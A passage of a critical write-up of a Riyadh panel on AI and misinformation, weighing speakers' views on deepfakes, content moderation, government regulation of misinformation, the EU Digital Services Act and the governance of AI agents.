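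Mansour came closest to a rebuttal. He said that lies are as old as humanity and that AI speeds them up, but that the real problem is the people, companies and states that abuse it. He argued that most misinformation isn't harmful enough to remove. The Oversight Board had told Meta to leave up a manipulated video of President Biden and advised labelling such material. Carfagna was right that cheap, convincing fakes change the scale of the problem, but Mansour's view is the better guide to what a government should be allowed to do about it.

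That question mattered in Riyadh because Saudi courts have given people long prison sentences for posts on social media. O'Donohue asked who would moderate the regulator if a government decided what counts as misinformation. Carfagna then asked him about priorities for regulation and whether other countries would copy the EU's Digital Services Act. She didn't ask Alwagait or Al-Qaed how their own governments decide what counts as misinformation. An hour is short for six speakers, and hosts rarely welcome such a question, but as a journalist she was the person on stage best placed to ask it.

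She concluded by discussing AI agents. She called the change a human revolution, not an industrial one, because people were acting in the world together with artificial agents for the first time. She said her AI would soon talk to another person's AI and arrange for her and that person to meet. She thought sector-by-sector rules could not manage this and that the whole "ecosystem" needed governance, but she didn't say who would govern it. Less than two years later, she had an artificial agent of her own on *Codice*.
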